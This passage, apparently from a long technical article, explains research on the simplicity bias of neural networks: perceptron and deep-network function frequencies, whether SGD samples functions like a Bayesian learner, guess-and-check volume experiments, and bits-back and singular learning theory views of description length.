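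Valle-Pérez and colleagues also calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each truth table that appeared in 100 million draws. All the functions with high frequencies had low complexity. As complexity increased, the highest frequency at each level fell roughly exponentially, in line with the general upper limit for simple maps. They left out functions that appeared only once, because the true frequency of such a function may be far below one in 100 million. Networks with more than two hidden layers (layers before the output neuron) favoured low complexity somewhat more strongly.

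The general limit does not prove that networks are biased, because it also allows all functions to be equally frequent. There is a direct proof of bias for perceptrons.

### An exact result for perceptrons

A perceptron without a threshold term answers 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Let T be the number of inputs, out of all 2^n, for which it answers 1. Mingard and colleagues prove that T takes each value from 0 to 2^n - 1 with probability 2^-n. T cannot be 2^n, because the all-zeros input always gives a sum of 0. The result holds for any smooth distribution of weights that stays the same when the sign of any weight is reversed.

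Suppose that there are two inputs and that the weights have sizes 1 and 2. Each of the four combinations of signs is equally likely:

| Weights | Sum for input 10 | Sum for input 01 | Sum for input 11 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1, -2 | -1 | -2 | -3 | 0 |
| 1, -2 | 1 | -2 | -1 | 1 |
| -1, 2 | -1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Every combination gives a different T, so each value of T has a probability of 1/4.

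The proof shows that this happens for weights of any size. Let s be the total size of the positive weights. Take an input x and flip each digit that belongs to a positive weight to get a new input x*. The sizes of the weights where x* has a 1 add up to s minus the weighted sum for x. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 on x exactly when the total for x* is less than s. Each x* comes from only one x, so T is the number of inputs with a total below s. Since s is one of these 2^n totals, T is its position, counting from 0, when we sort the totals from smallest to largest. Two combinations of signs could share a position only if two different groups of weights had the same total size, which has probability zero.

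With seven inputs, about 95% of functions chosen uniformly at random have a T between 53 and 75, but a random perceptron falls in that range only 18% of the time. The function that always answers 0 is the only one with T = 0, so the perceptron computes it with probability 1/128. Seven functions share T = 1 and have a probability of 1/896 each. Each value of T near 64 belongs to far more functions, which share the same total probability of 1/128.

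This already implies some bias towards short formulas. A formula for any function can list the T inputs with answer 1, or the 2^n - T inputs with answer 0 if they are fewer. It needs at most n × min(T, 2^n - T) - 1 ANDs and ORs. With seven inputs, the perceptron has a 16% chance of producing a function with T at most 10 or at least 118, for which 69 ANDs and ORs are enough. Fewer than one in 10^23 of all functions are so unbalanced.

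### Unbalanced outputs and short descriptions

The entropy of a function measures how evenly its answers are divided. If p is the fraction of inputs with answer 1, the entropy is

H = -p log2 p - (1 - p) log2 (1 - p)

Entropy is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a balanced one, which gives each answer to half the inputs. The theorem shows that perceptrons are biased towards functions with low entropy, but low entropy is a different property from having a short description.

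A function with low entropy, whose truth table is mostly 0s or mostly 1s, can't have a very long description. For example, a truth table of 128 bits with exactly ten 1s can be described with about 48 bits and a fixed set of instructions. But a function with a short description can have the highest possible entropy. The function that copies its last input has a very short program, yet its truth table, 010101..., is half 1s. A learner whose bias depended only on entropy would treat this function the same as any patternless function with 64 1s.

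To separate the two kinds of bias, Mingard and colleagues compared functions with the same T, the number of 1s in the truth table. Among those with T = 64, the most frequent were the seven that each copy one input. These were more frequent than any function with T = 47, even though functions with T = 47 have lower entropy. No truth table with T = 47 can have such a regular pattern.

They also tried inputs of -1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1. Changing the sign of every input then changes the sign of the weighted sum, so a perceptron without a threshold term outputs 1 for exactly half of the inputs, and every function it computes has an entropy of 1. In small perceptrons of this kind, some functions were still much more frequent than others, and frequency still tended to fall as Lempel-Ziv complexity rose, which a preference for low entropy can't explain.

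Mingard and colleagues suggest that the additional bias comes from the conditions that the weights must satisfy. To copy the last input, for example, a perceptron needs negative weights on all the other inputs and a positive last weight larger than their combined magnitude. Functions with less regular truth tables tend to need more conditions that compare sums of several weights, so the researchers conjecture that these functions occupy less of the weight space.

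This bias depends on how the weights are distributed, although the distribution of T does not. If each weight is uniform between -1 and 1, a network with n inputs copies the last input with probability 2^-n / n!. For five inputs, this is 1 in 3,840, about three times the average for functions with the same T. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the probability is about ten times the average.

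The formula also shows that simple functions can be rare in networks. With 20 uniform weights, copying the last input has a frequency complexity of about 81 bits, compared with 20 bits for always answering 0. Yet the program for copying the last of n inputs hardly gets longer as n grows. Parity also has a short program, but a perceptron can't compute it even for two inputs. Alaskandarani and Dingle found many simple but rare outputs in other maps and report that the same pattern appears in machine learning.

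### What extra layers do

Adding layers strengthens the bias towards low entropy in ReLU networks. Mingard and colleagues prove this for networks with infinitely wide layers and no threshold terms. Their proof follows the correlation between the sums that a random network produces for two different inputs. If the correlation is ρ and θ is the angle whose cosine is ρ, one more layer changes the correlation to

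[sin θ + (π - θ) cos θ] / π

This is always greater than ρ, unless ρ is already 1. The probability that the network gives the two inputs different answers is θ/π, so it falls with every layer. For example, the inputs 1000000 and 0100000 have no correlation at the start:

| Hidden layers | Correlation | Probability of different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 34% |
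| 3 | 0.60 | 29% |

In a very deep network, the correlation approaches 1 for every pair of inputs, so a random draw almost always gives a constant function. Large random threshold terms have a similar effect, even in a perceptron, because they outweigh the inputs. This extreme bias towards the simplest functions is of little help when the data contain both answers, because it leaves too little probability for the more complex functions that fit such data.

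### Weakening the bias on purpose

A network with a simplicity bias might learn well for some other reason. Researchers therefore wanted to change the bias and see whether learning changed with it. ReLU networks are unsuitable because their bias hardly depends on the size of the weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used the activation function tanh, which maps every sum to a value between -1 and 1.

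With large weights, a deep tanh network becomes chaotic, meaning small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million sets of Gaussian weights for a network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. They varied the weight scale, which sets the standard deviation of the weights, from 1 to 8. At a scale of 1, the frequencies of functions resembled those of ReLU networks. At larger scales, the bias towards simple functions was much weaker.

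The researchers estimate that even at a scale of 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^-39, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^-14 and would appear, on average, about once in 30 trillion networks drawn.

Even if each simple function is much more likely than each complex one, an untrained network may still be more likely to compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^-K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity receives about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^-0.9K, the total for each level grows as 2^0.1K. Together, functions of complexity 120 are then about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity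 20.

Mingard and colleagues found that functions were spread almost evenly over levels of complexity at a weight scale of 1, but almost all were complex at a scale of 8. The Zipf curve for ReLU networks is similarly even, since its formula gives the functions from any rank r to rank 2r a total probability of about 1/128.

To see how this affects learning, the researchers trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each of several target functions. When the target was simple, networks with a weight scale of 8 made many more errors than those with a scale of 1. The networks with a scale of 8 usually learned functions more complex than the target, while those with a scale of 1 usually learned simpler ones. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at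 random among the 2^64 functions that fitted the examples did no better than guessing.

In another test, the researchers discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. Errors were lowest when this limit equalled the target's complexity. As the researchers raised the limit further, the unbiased learner's errors grew steadily, but those of the networks with a scale of 1 barely changed. These networks rarely produced the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

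The researchers found a similar pattern in larger tanh networks trained on the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Networks with larger initial weights made more errors on new images. On MNIST, larger weights also made random networks more likely to compute complex functions. When the researchers made the target more complex by replacing 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, the advantage of small weights shrank.

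These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation across existing networks, because the researchers changed the bias themselves. However, the weight scale also determines where training starts and may change how it proceeds, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the whole difference comes from how often each function occurs in untrained networks.

Not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. The 2019 paper mentions earlier work by Yang and Salman in which some networks seemed to have no bias, and Mingard and colleagues trace this to settings deep in the chaotic range. They expect this to be possible with tanh but probably not with ReLU. The 2025 paper cites work by Bhattamishra and others as further support for a simplicity bias in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

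### Which kind of simplicity do networks favour?

Each experiment uses a computable stand-in for description length. Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared several on the same sample of random networks. Besides Lempel-Ziv complexity and entropy, they used:

- the number of operations in a minimised formula that joins groups of ANDed inputs with ORs
- sensitivity, based on how often the answer changes when one or two input digits change
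- the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs whose answer would change if one suitably chosen digit changed

All of these correlated with frequency and with one another, although they differed in which regularities they detected. The following functions of seven inputs all have short programs, but the stand-ins rate them very differently:

| Function | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Entropy | Single-digit changes that alter the answer | Critical sample ratio |
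|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 only if all inputs are 1 | 17.5 | 0.07 | 1.6% | 6% |
| Copy the last input | 21 | 1 | 14% | 100% |
| Parity | 91 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The function that copies its last input has the highest possible critical sample ratio, because changing the last digit always changes the answer. Parity has the highest possible value on the last three measures, and its shortest formula of the kind described above is also long, with 64 groups of seven inputs each.

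Entropy is the easiest stand-in to rule out as a full explanation, because functions with the same entropy still differ in frequency. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that entropy doesn't fully explain the errors of trained networks either. They used only balanced target functions, which all have an entropy of 1, and trained a slightly smaller network on 64 random examples of each. The networks still made more errors on targets with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity. Errors also rose with sensitivity, so this test doesn't establish which of those two measures is closer to the networks' bias.

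Lempel-Ziv complexity also has weaknesses. It depends on the order in which the truth table lists the inputs, and that order is not part of the function. The researchers consider this effect negligible for simple orderings. They also found that networks could do better than chance on some targets with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity, but not on truly random functions. They conclude that the networks may be sensitive to regularities that Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't capture. But they generated these targets by giving the same network random weights, so the targets were functions the network already tended to compute, and the result doesn't show that those regularities correspond to short programs.

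Low sensitivity fits the theory for wide ReLU networks better than short description length does, because these networks tend to give similar inputs the same answer. A wide network with one hidden layer and no threshold terms gives 1111111 and 1111110 different answers in only about 12% of draws. To compute parity, it would have to give different answers within each of the 448 pairs of inputs that differ in one digit. This suggests that parity is rare in such networks despite its short program. Measuring its frequency directly would help distinguish a bias against sensitive functions from a bias against long descriptions.

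Smoothness, the tendency to give nearby inputs the same answer, is probably too weak on its own to explain learning from images. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue this by dividing the input space into small cells. Suppose a learner prefers functions that are constant within each cell, but favours all such functions equally. With ten divisions along each dimension, three dimensions give 1,000 cells and 2^1000 such functions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which would give 10^784 cells. No realistic number of examples could cover them, so the learner also needs some preference about how distant cells relate.

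For networks that classify images, researchers have to approximate these probabilities, so the evidence is less direct. If the layers are infinitely wide and the weights random, the network's output sums for any fixed set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which researchers can use to estimate the probability of a given set of answers. Valle-Pérez and colleagues checked this approximation on ten MNIST images by drawing 10 million sets of weights for a network of ordinary width, and the sampled frequencies closely matched the estimates. They then used 250 random networks to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The labellings with higher estimated probability had lower critical sample ratios.

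The same method can test whether the functions that networks favour resemble those found in real data. The researchers took 10,000 images from each of three collections, divided the classes into two groups, and estimated the probability that a random network would label all the images correctly. As they randomised a growing share of the labels, the estimated probability fell by many orders of magnitude. This supports the claim that random networks favour labellings like the real ones, whichever measure of simplicity best describes those labellings.

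## Does training pick functions by their frequency among weight settings?

Untrained networks often favour simple functions, but training changes the weights and could lead to functions that random weights almost never produce. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that gradient descent reaches each function about as often as random weights would produce it, counting only the random draws that fit the training data.

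Suppose only three functions fit the data, with frequencies of 8, 1 and 1 per million weight settings. Among random weight settings that fit the data, 80% would produce the first function and 10% would produce each of the others. If training picks functions by their frequency, about 800 of 1,000 training runs from different random starting weights should end at the first function. If only 300 did, something besides frequency would be affecting which function training picks.

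In Bayesian terms, the weight-space frequencies are the prior, and the shares of 80%, 10% and 10% are the probabilities after seeing the data. Training that reproduced these shares would be a Bayesian sampler. Weight-space frequency would then explain why trained networks generalise, and gradient descent would only be a faster way to reach functions that guessing would eventually find. If training produced different shares, part of the explanation must come from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

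The hypothesis roughly matches experiments with wide networks and thousands of images. But with a few dozen images, trained networks do much better than random networks that fit the same data.

### Estimating the two probabilities

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 MNIST digits, labelled as even or odd, and a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. They identified each function by how it classified 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of classifications, and they assumed that a network this large could produce any of them while fitting the training data.

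They trained the network from a million random starting points by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, then counted how many runs ended at each function.

They estimated the other probability with the Gaussian approximation for very wide networks, because they couldn't do it by drawing networks until some fitted the training images. With the approximation, they could fix the output sums for the training images close to their targets, 1 for odd and -1 for even, and then draw the sums for the test images directly. They drew a million sets of test answers this way.

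The two methods agreed closely. Their probabilities for the most frequent functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function was only 10^-30. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under either method. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples.

The random samples also generalised well, with an average error of 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for the trained networks. More than half of all possible sets of answers contain 47 to 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 contains three or fewer. The random samples could have such low error rates only if accurate functions had far higher frequencies among weight settings than inaccurate ones.

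Mingard and colleagues found correlations of varying strength in other settings, where they mostly used Adam, a variant of SGD:

| Network | Task | Training examples | Test examples | Average error after training with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Two groups of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10,000 | 100 | 2.11% |
| Convolutional, a design for images | Two groups of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10,000 | 100 | 2.25% |
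| LSTM, a design for sequences | Positive or negative film reviews | 45,000 | 50 | 4.28% |
| Fully connected | Radar readings of the ionosphere | 301 | 50 | 4.59% |

The match is less remarkable than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. The researchers also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. The probability of a function is then roughly a product of 100 numbers, one for each image, so the match mainly requires that the two methods tend to make errors on the same images.

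Still, similar accuracy does not guarantee such a match. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, had an average error of 1.69% on the same digits, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

### What the Gaussian approximation assumes

The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide layers, so Mingard and colleagues chose wide networks to come close to this limit. Earlier work had found the approximation accurate for the prior frequencies of functions, but conditioning on 10,000 labels is a more demanding use. Mingard and colleagues cite a study by Wenzel and others that found larger differences between trained networks and random networks of finite width.

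The approximation also leaves out feature learning. A feature is a pattern in the input that a hidden neuron responds to. In the infinitely wide limit, fitting the data changes how the output neuron combines the features, but the features stay as they were in a typical random network. Training a network of ordinary width can change the features too. So on a task that requires new features, the Gaussian estimate might match neither the trained networks nor the finite random networks that fit the data.

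The close match on MNIST suggests that feature learning made little difference there. But telling even digits from odd ones is easy for modern networks, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where learned features matter more.

When the researchers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed a second approximation to estimate the probabilities. The match was looser, and they think this approximation may be the reason.

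### Batch size, learning rate and wrong labels

Training settings such as batch size and learning rate affect the result, which they should not do if training only sampled functions by their frequency. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 examples increased the average error on MNIST from 1.13% to 2.67%. Multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by four then lowered the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved accuracy instead.

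Mingard and colleagues reply that these are second-order effects. They distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make a network that already generalises somewhat better. A change in error from 1% to 3% concerns the second question, since a learner without any useful bias would be wrong about half the time.

Other evidence supports this distinction. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image network called VGG13 with 11 gradient methods and two methods without gradients. The results differed, but every method generalised far better than a linear model. The bias these methods share could come from the network itself.

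Wrong training labels caused a much larger discrepancy. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST labels, the trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the random samples. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, so most runs ended at functions that did not appear among the random samples.

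The researchers explain both the usual match and this failure with a heuristic argument, not a proof. They compare the region of weight space that expresses a function with the region of starting points from which training reaches it. Suppose the path of training can make a function up to 1,000 times more or less likely than its frequency implies. The most frequent functions still dominate if frequencies differ by a factor of 10^20, but if they differ only by a factor of 100, the path can determine which function training finds. Wrong labels make the differences in frequency smaller, so the path matters more.

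Mathematical results guarantee a match only under stronger conditions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) shows that SGD would sample weights with the right Bayesian probabilities if its random noise had a suitable size and were the same everywhere and in every direction, but the noise of real SGD varies with direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt and others, 2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with well-chosen settings the bouncing approximates Bayesian sampling near that optimum. That result does not determine how often training reaches one function rather than another.

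### Guessing weights until the data fit

A more direct test is to draw real networks at random and keep those that fit the training examples. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) call this method guess and check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They used a LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between -1 and 1. The networks had to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using 2 to 32 training examples.

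The method cannot scale much further. A learner that guesses labels at random gets all 32 two-class examples right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With ten classes, 30 examples would take about 10^30 attempts.

The guessed networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD. The same network could also fit the training examples while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so its size did not force this result. The researchers proposed that, among weights that fit the data, those that generalise well take up a far larger volume of weight space than those that don't. This volume hypothesis is weaker than the Bayesian-sampler hypothesis, which concerns the probability of each function.

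The researchers normalised the weights, then compared only guessed and trained networks with similar losses. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have higher losses. If SGD generalises better because it reaches lower losses, matching the losses removes the advantage the test was meant to detect.

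Another problem is that SGD's accuracy relative to guessing depends on how the starting weights are chosen, as Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between -1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard choice of starting weights, scaled separately for each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before.

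The original starting weights were large, which made the network's output sums large. Once all 16 answers were right, the loss was therefore tiny, and SGD almost stopped changing the weights. With smaller starting weights, SGD kept changing them and moved the boundary between the two classes further from the examples. Smaller weights did not improve guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this ReLU network by the same positive number never changes the network's answers.

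Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images. Further training improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained in the usual way. In this experiment, SGD clearly tended to find functions that are uncommon among random networks that fit the images.

The guessed networks still classified more than four fifths of the test images correctly, far better than chance. Teney and others argue in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that the network's design explains this. They reproduced Chiang and colleagues' results with a different loss, but could not do so with a network designed to have no preference for simple functions.

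### When a narrow network can explain the labels

Buzaglo, Harel and others prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) that a typical random network that fits the data generalises if a much narrower network generated the labels. Their theorem assumes that each weight can take only a fixed number of values. They prove it by counting weight settings that make the wide network compute the same function as the narrow one.

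Suppose a network with five neurons per layer produced the labels, and we have a larger network with 100 neurons per layer. The larger network has 10,000 weights between two adjacent layers. To make five of its neurons behave like the narrow network, we have to fix the 500 weights that lead into them, copying 25 from the narrow network and setting the other 475 to 0. The remaining 9,500 weights can take any value, provided the weights from the other 95 neurons in the last hidden layer to the output neuron are 0.

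If each weight has four possible values, fixing 500 weights per layer takes 1,000 bits. With ten layers, and ignoring the input and output weights, a random network computes the narrow network's function with probability at least 2^-10000. The PAC-Bayes bound for classifiers depends on the total probability of the networks that fit, which is at least this large. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the average error is about 14%. A bound based on all 100,000 weights would be 277%, which is useless.

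The argument breaks down for weights that can take any real value, because an exact copy of the narrow network then has probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this by letting every weight vary slightly. Small errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so a deeper narrow network needs more precisely chosen weights. For a narrow network of width w and depth d inside a network of width W and depth D, their general bound on the error rate is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

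w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of training examples. For a fixed W and D, a simpler explanation of the labels gives a better guarantee, even though the random draw takes no account of simplicity.

Madhow and Wang also bound the error rate when a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. For large n, the bound is about W × ε, again up to logarithmic factors. For a layer of 1,000 neurons and 1% wrong labels, this gives 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

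These theorems prove that networks can generalise without a helpful bias from the optimiser, provided that a small enough network can explain the data. They do not show that gradient descent samples in the same way, or that such a small network exists for photographs or language.

### Larger training sets

Guess and check is too slow for hundreds of examples, but methods from statistical physics can estimate how many networks fit the examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used one of these methods, the Wang-Landau algorithm, in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They restricted every weight to -1 or 1, which makes the number of possible networks finite.

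The algorithm walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It records the training and test accuracy of each network it visits and favours moves towards combinations of the two that it has visited less often. The number of networks with each combination can be worked out from how strongly the algorithm must favour that combination to visit all of them equally often. Among networks that fit all the training images, the number with a given test accuracy falls so steeply on both sides of its peak that a randomly chosen network almost certainly has a test accuracy close to the peak.

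The following results are for the smallest of three networks, with 75,958 weights, on tasks with ten classes:

| Images | Training examples | Random networks that fit | Gradient descent on all examples at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
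| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training generally shrinks as the data grow, which could reconcile the conflicting earlier results. As examples are added, the functions that fit them become more alike, so the optimiser's bias matters less. Mingard and colleagues had also found a closer match when they increased their training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

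But trained networks were more accurate than random networks in every comparison. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600, though the accuracy gap in percentage points shrank. On Fashion-MNIST, both the ratio and the gap shrank with more training images.

Other volume estimates favour random sampling more strongly. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found very high test accuracy among typical networks that fit the training data, but only for a small network that learned a simple spiral pattern. Pakman and colleagues describe later work by Yang and others with larger training sets. In many of its examples, typical networks with low training loss generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD,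 though in one case the advantage disappeared for wide networks.

Networks can also differ in ways that their test accuracy doesn't show. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). After memorising new, noisy data, networks sampled by volume kept a test accuracy of about 95%, while those trained with AdamW, another variant of SGD, fell to about 75%. This doesn't contradict the Bayesian-sampler hypothesis, because two networks can compute the same function with different weights and respond differently to further training.

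No direct test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover networks as large as those used in practice, such as large language models. The largest network that Pakman and colleagues studied has 151,862 weights, and its estimate with 600 MNIST images took 645 hours (about 27 days). They leave networks with ordinary, continuous weights to future work.

### The dispute over width and depth

Changing a network's size can help separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture (the network's design). The optimiser is the likely reason if a change helps trained networks but not those with guessed weights, and the architecture is the likely reason if the change affects both alike.

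Peleg and Hein applied this test to three kinds of network, with up to 32 training images. Widening the networks made SGD more accurate but hardly affected guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guessing less accurate, and SGD stayed the same or got worse, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts when there are more data.

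Chiang and colleagues had concluded that width helps guessed networks too. They compared networks at the same normalised loss, but losses normalised their way are not comparable across widths. When Peleg and Hein instead normalised by how sharply the output responds to changes in the input, wider guessed networks were less accurate than narrower ones with the same loss.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and others find a different pattern in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network built by multiplying matrices. They prove that guess and check gets worse as width increases, where it is inferior to gradient descent, and improves as depth increases.

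The findings for random networks that fit the data therefore conflict:

| Study | Setting | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes, up to 32 images | Little change | Less accurate |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* | Matrix factorisation | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, 30 to 600 images, weights of -1 or 1 | Slightly more accurate in five of six cases | Mixed |
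| Zhang | Spiral pattern | Not tested | More accurate |

Pakman and colleagues suspect that such differences depend on the particular networks and data. If so, the optimiser accounts for a larger share of generalisation in some cases than in others, and a measurement on one small network is a poor guide to another.

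## Can a share of weight space be read as a description length?

If one in 2^80 weight settings makes a network compute some function, the function's frequency complexity is 80 bits. Writing down a single weight setting may take far more than that, so it isn't obvious that the function can be described in 80 bits. The bits-back argument, from Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp's 1993 paper *Keeping the neural networks simple by minimizing the description length of the weights*, shows how a sender can reduce the net description length to 80 bits.

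### Getting bits back

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a trained network and a compressed photograph to a receiver who already knows the network's layout. Each weight setting takes 100 bits to write down, and 2^20 settings serve equally well. The sender numbers these settings, reads the next 20 bits of the photograph as a number, and sends the setting with that number. The receiver makes the same numbered list, finds the position of the setting he received, and recovers the 20 bits. Because the 100 bits she sent also delivered 20 bits of the photograph, the network added only 80 bits to the total transmission.

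If all 2^100 settings are equally likely, the 2^20 equivalent ones have a share of 2^-80. The net description length is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share, or 80 bits. The sender saves bits only if she has something else to send, and the receiver must be able to work out which settings are equivalent. Without a second message, she could use an interval code, which is about one bit longer, but she and the receiver would then both have to calculate the shares of all the functions.

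The net length of the message doesn't depend on how precisely the sender writes the weights. If the 100 bits describe ten weights of 10 bits each, adding a bit to every weight lengthens the message to 110 bits. It also splits each equivalent setting into 2^10 finer ones, making about 2^30 in total, so the sender gets 30 bits back. The net length is still 80 bits, which is why the argument also works for weights that can take any real value.

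### How fast the volume shrinks

With real-valued weights, we have to decide how much worse than the best setting a setting can be and still count as equivalent. Let w* be a weight setting where the loss is lowest, at least among nearby settings. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space taken up by settings near w* whose loss exceeds that of w* by at most ε. As ε shrinks, this share follows the law

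V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m-1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the share by a factor of about 100^λ. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, has a smaller effect, and c is a constant. This law is central to singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions.

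Here are three examples with two weights, each between -1 and 1. The costs in brackets are the negative base-2 logarithms of the shares.

| Excess loss | Shape of the region | Share for ε = 0.01 | Share for ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | Disc | 0.79% (7.0 bits) | 0.0079% (13.6 bits) | 1 |
| w1² | Strip | 10% (3.3 bits) | 1% (6.6 bits) | 1/2 |
| w1² × w2² | Cross | 33% (1.6 bits) | 5.6% (4.2 bits) | 1/2 |

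The disc is the regular case, in which every direction away from the best setting raises the loss. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2. The strip is degenerate because w2 has no effect, so only w1 has to be precise. The cross arises when a network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and the correct output is always 0. Either weight can take any value if the other is 0. The cross has multiplicity 2, so its share shrinks a little more slowly than the strip's.

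Every ReLU network is degenerate, because one can scale up a neuron's input weights and scale down its output weights without changing what the network does. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, calls this symmetry a fairly boring technical point on its own. He is more interested in the fact that different regions of weight space can have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

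### The cost of fitting n examples

The bits-back argument also shows why λ appears in Watanabe's formula for the total cost of n examples. Let L be the average loss per example at w*, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the sender uses weights from the region with tolerance ε, encoding the data costs at most n × L + n × ε, and the weights cost log(1/V(ε)) after she gets her bits back. Leaving out the multiplicity, the total is at most

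n × L + n × ε + λ log(1/ε) + constant

A larger tolerance makes the weights cheaper but the data more expensive. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives n - λ/ε = 0, so the best tolerance is ε = λ/n. Substituting it gives

total cost ≈ n × L + λ log n

with an error that doesn't grow with n. This is Watanabe's free energy formula, in which the cost is the data's misfit plus λ log n. His full version also subtracts (m - 1) log log n. The free energy is the total surprise of a learner that averages over all weight settings, like the averaging learners in Solomonoff's bound. A full proof must also deal with random differences between the sample and its source.

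With a million examples, the term λ log n is about 20 bits for the disc, 10 bits for the strip, and 10,000 bits for a regular model with 1,000 weights. One more example raises the term by λ × (log(n + 1) - log n), or about λ/n, so a model with a lower λ also has a lower expected loss on new examples from the same source.

The formula also implies that the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a λ that is lower by 10 but a loss that is higher by 0.01 nats per example. The formula gives it the lower total until n reaches about 9,100, when its extra loss adds up to 91 nats and cancels its advantage of 10 log n. After that, a Bayesian learner shifts to the more accurate solution.

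Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that a code without a second message achieves the same leading terms. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of probability distributions that the network can express, spaced according to a tolerance proportional to 1/n. Each distribution gets a codeword whose length is the negative logarithm of its share of weight space. The sender transmits the codeword for the distribution nearest to the best fit, then the data encoded using that distribution. The total message is longer than one from a sender who knows the true distribution by λ log n - (m - 1) log log n, up to a bounded error. The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can express the true distribution exactly.

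### Spare weights as padding

We might expect a function that needs only a few weights to have a large share of weight space, because the remaining weights are free to vary. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) begins with the equivalent argument for programs. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long and equally likely, and the machine ignores any bits after a complete program. A function with a 100-bit program then has at least 2^900 programs, because the other 900 bits can be anything. Its share is at least 2^-100, even though the prior doesn't explicitly favour short programs.

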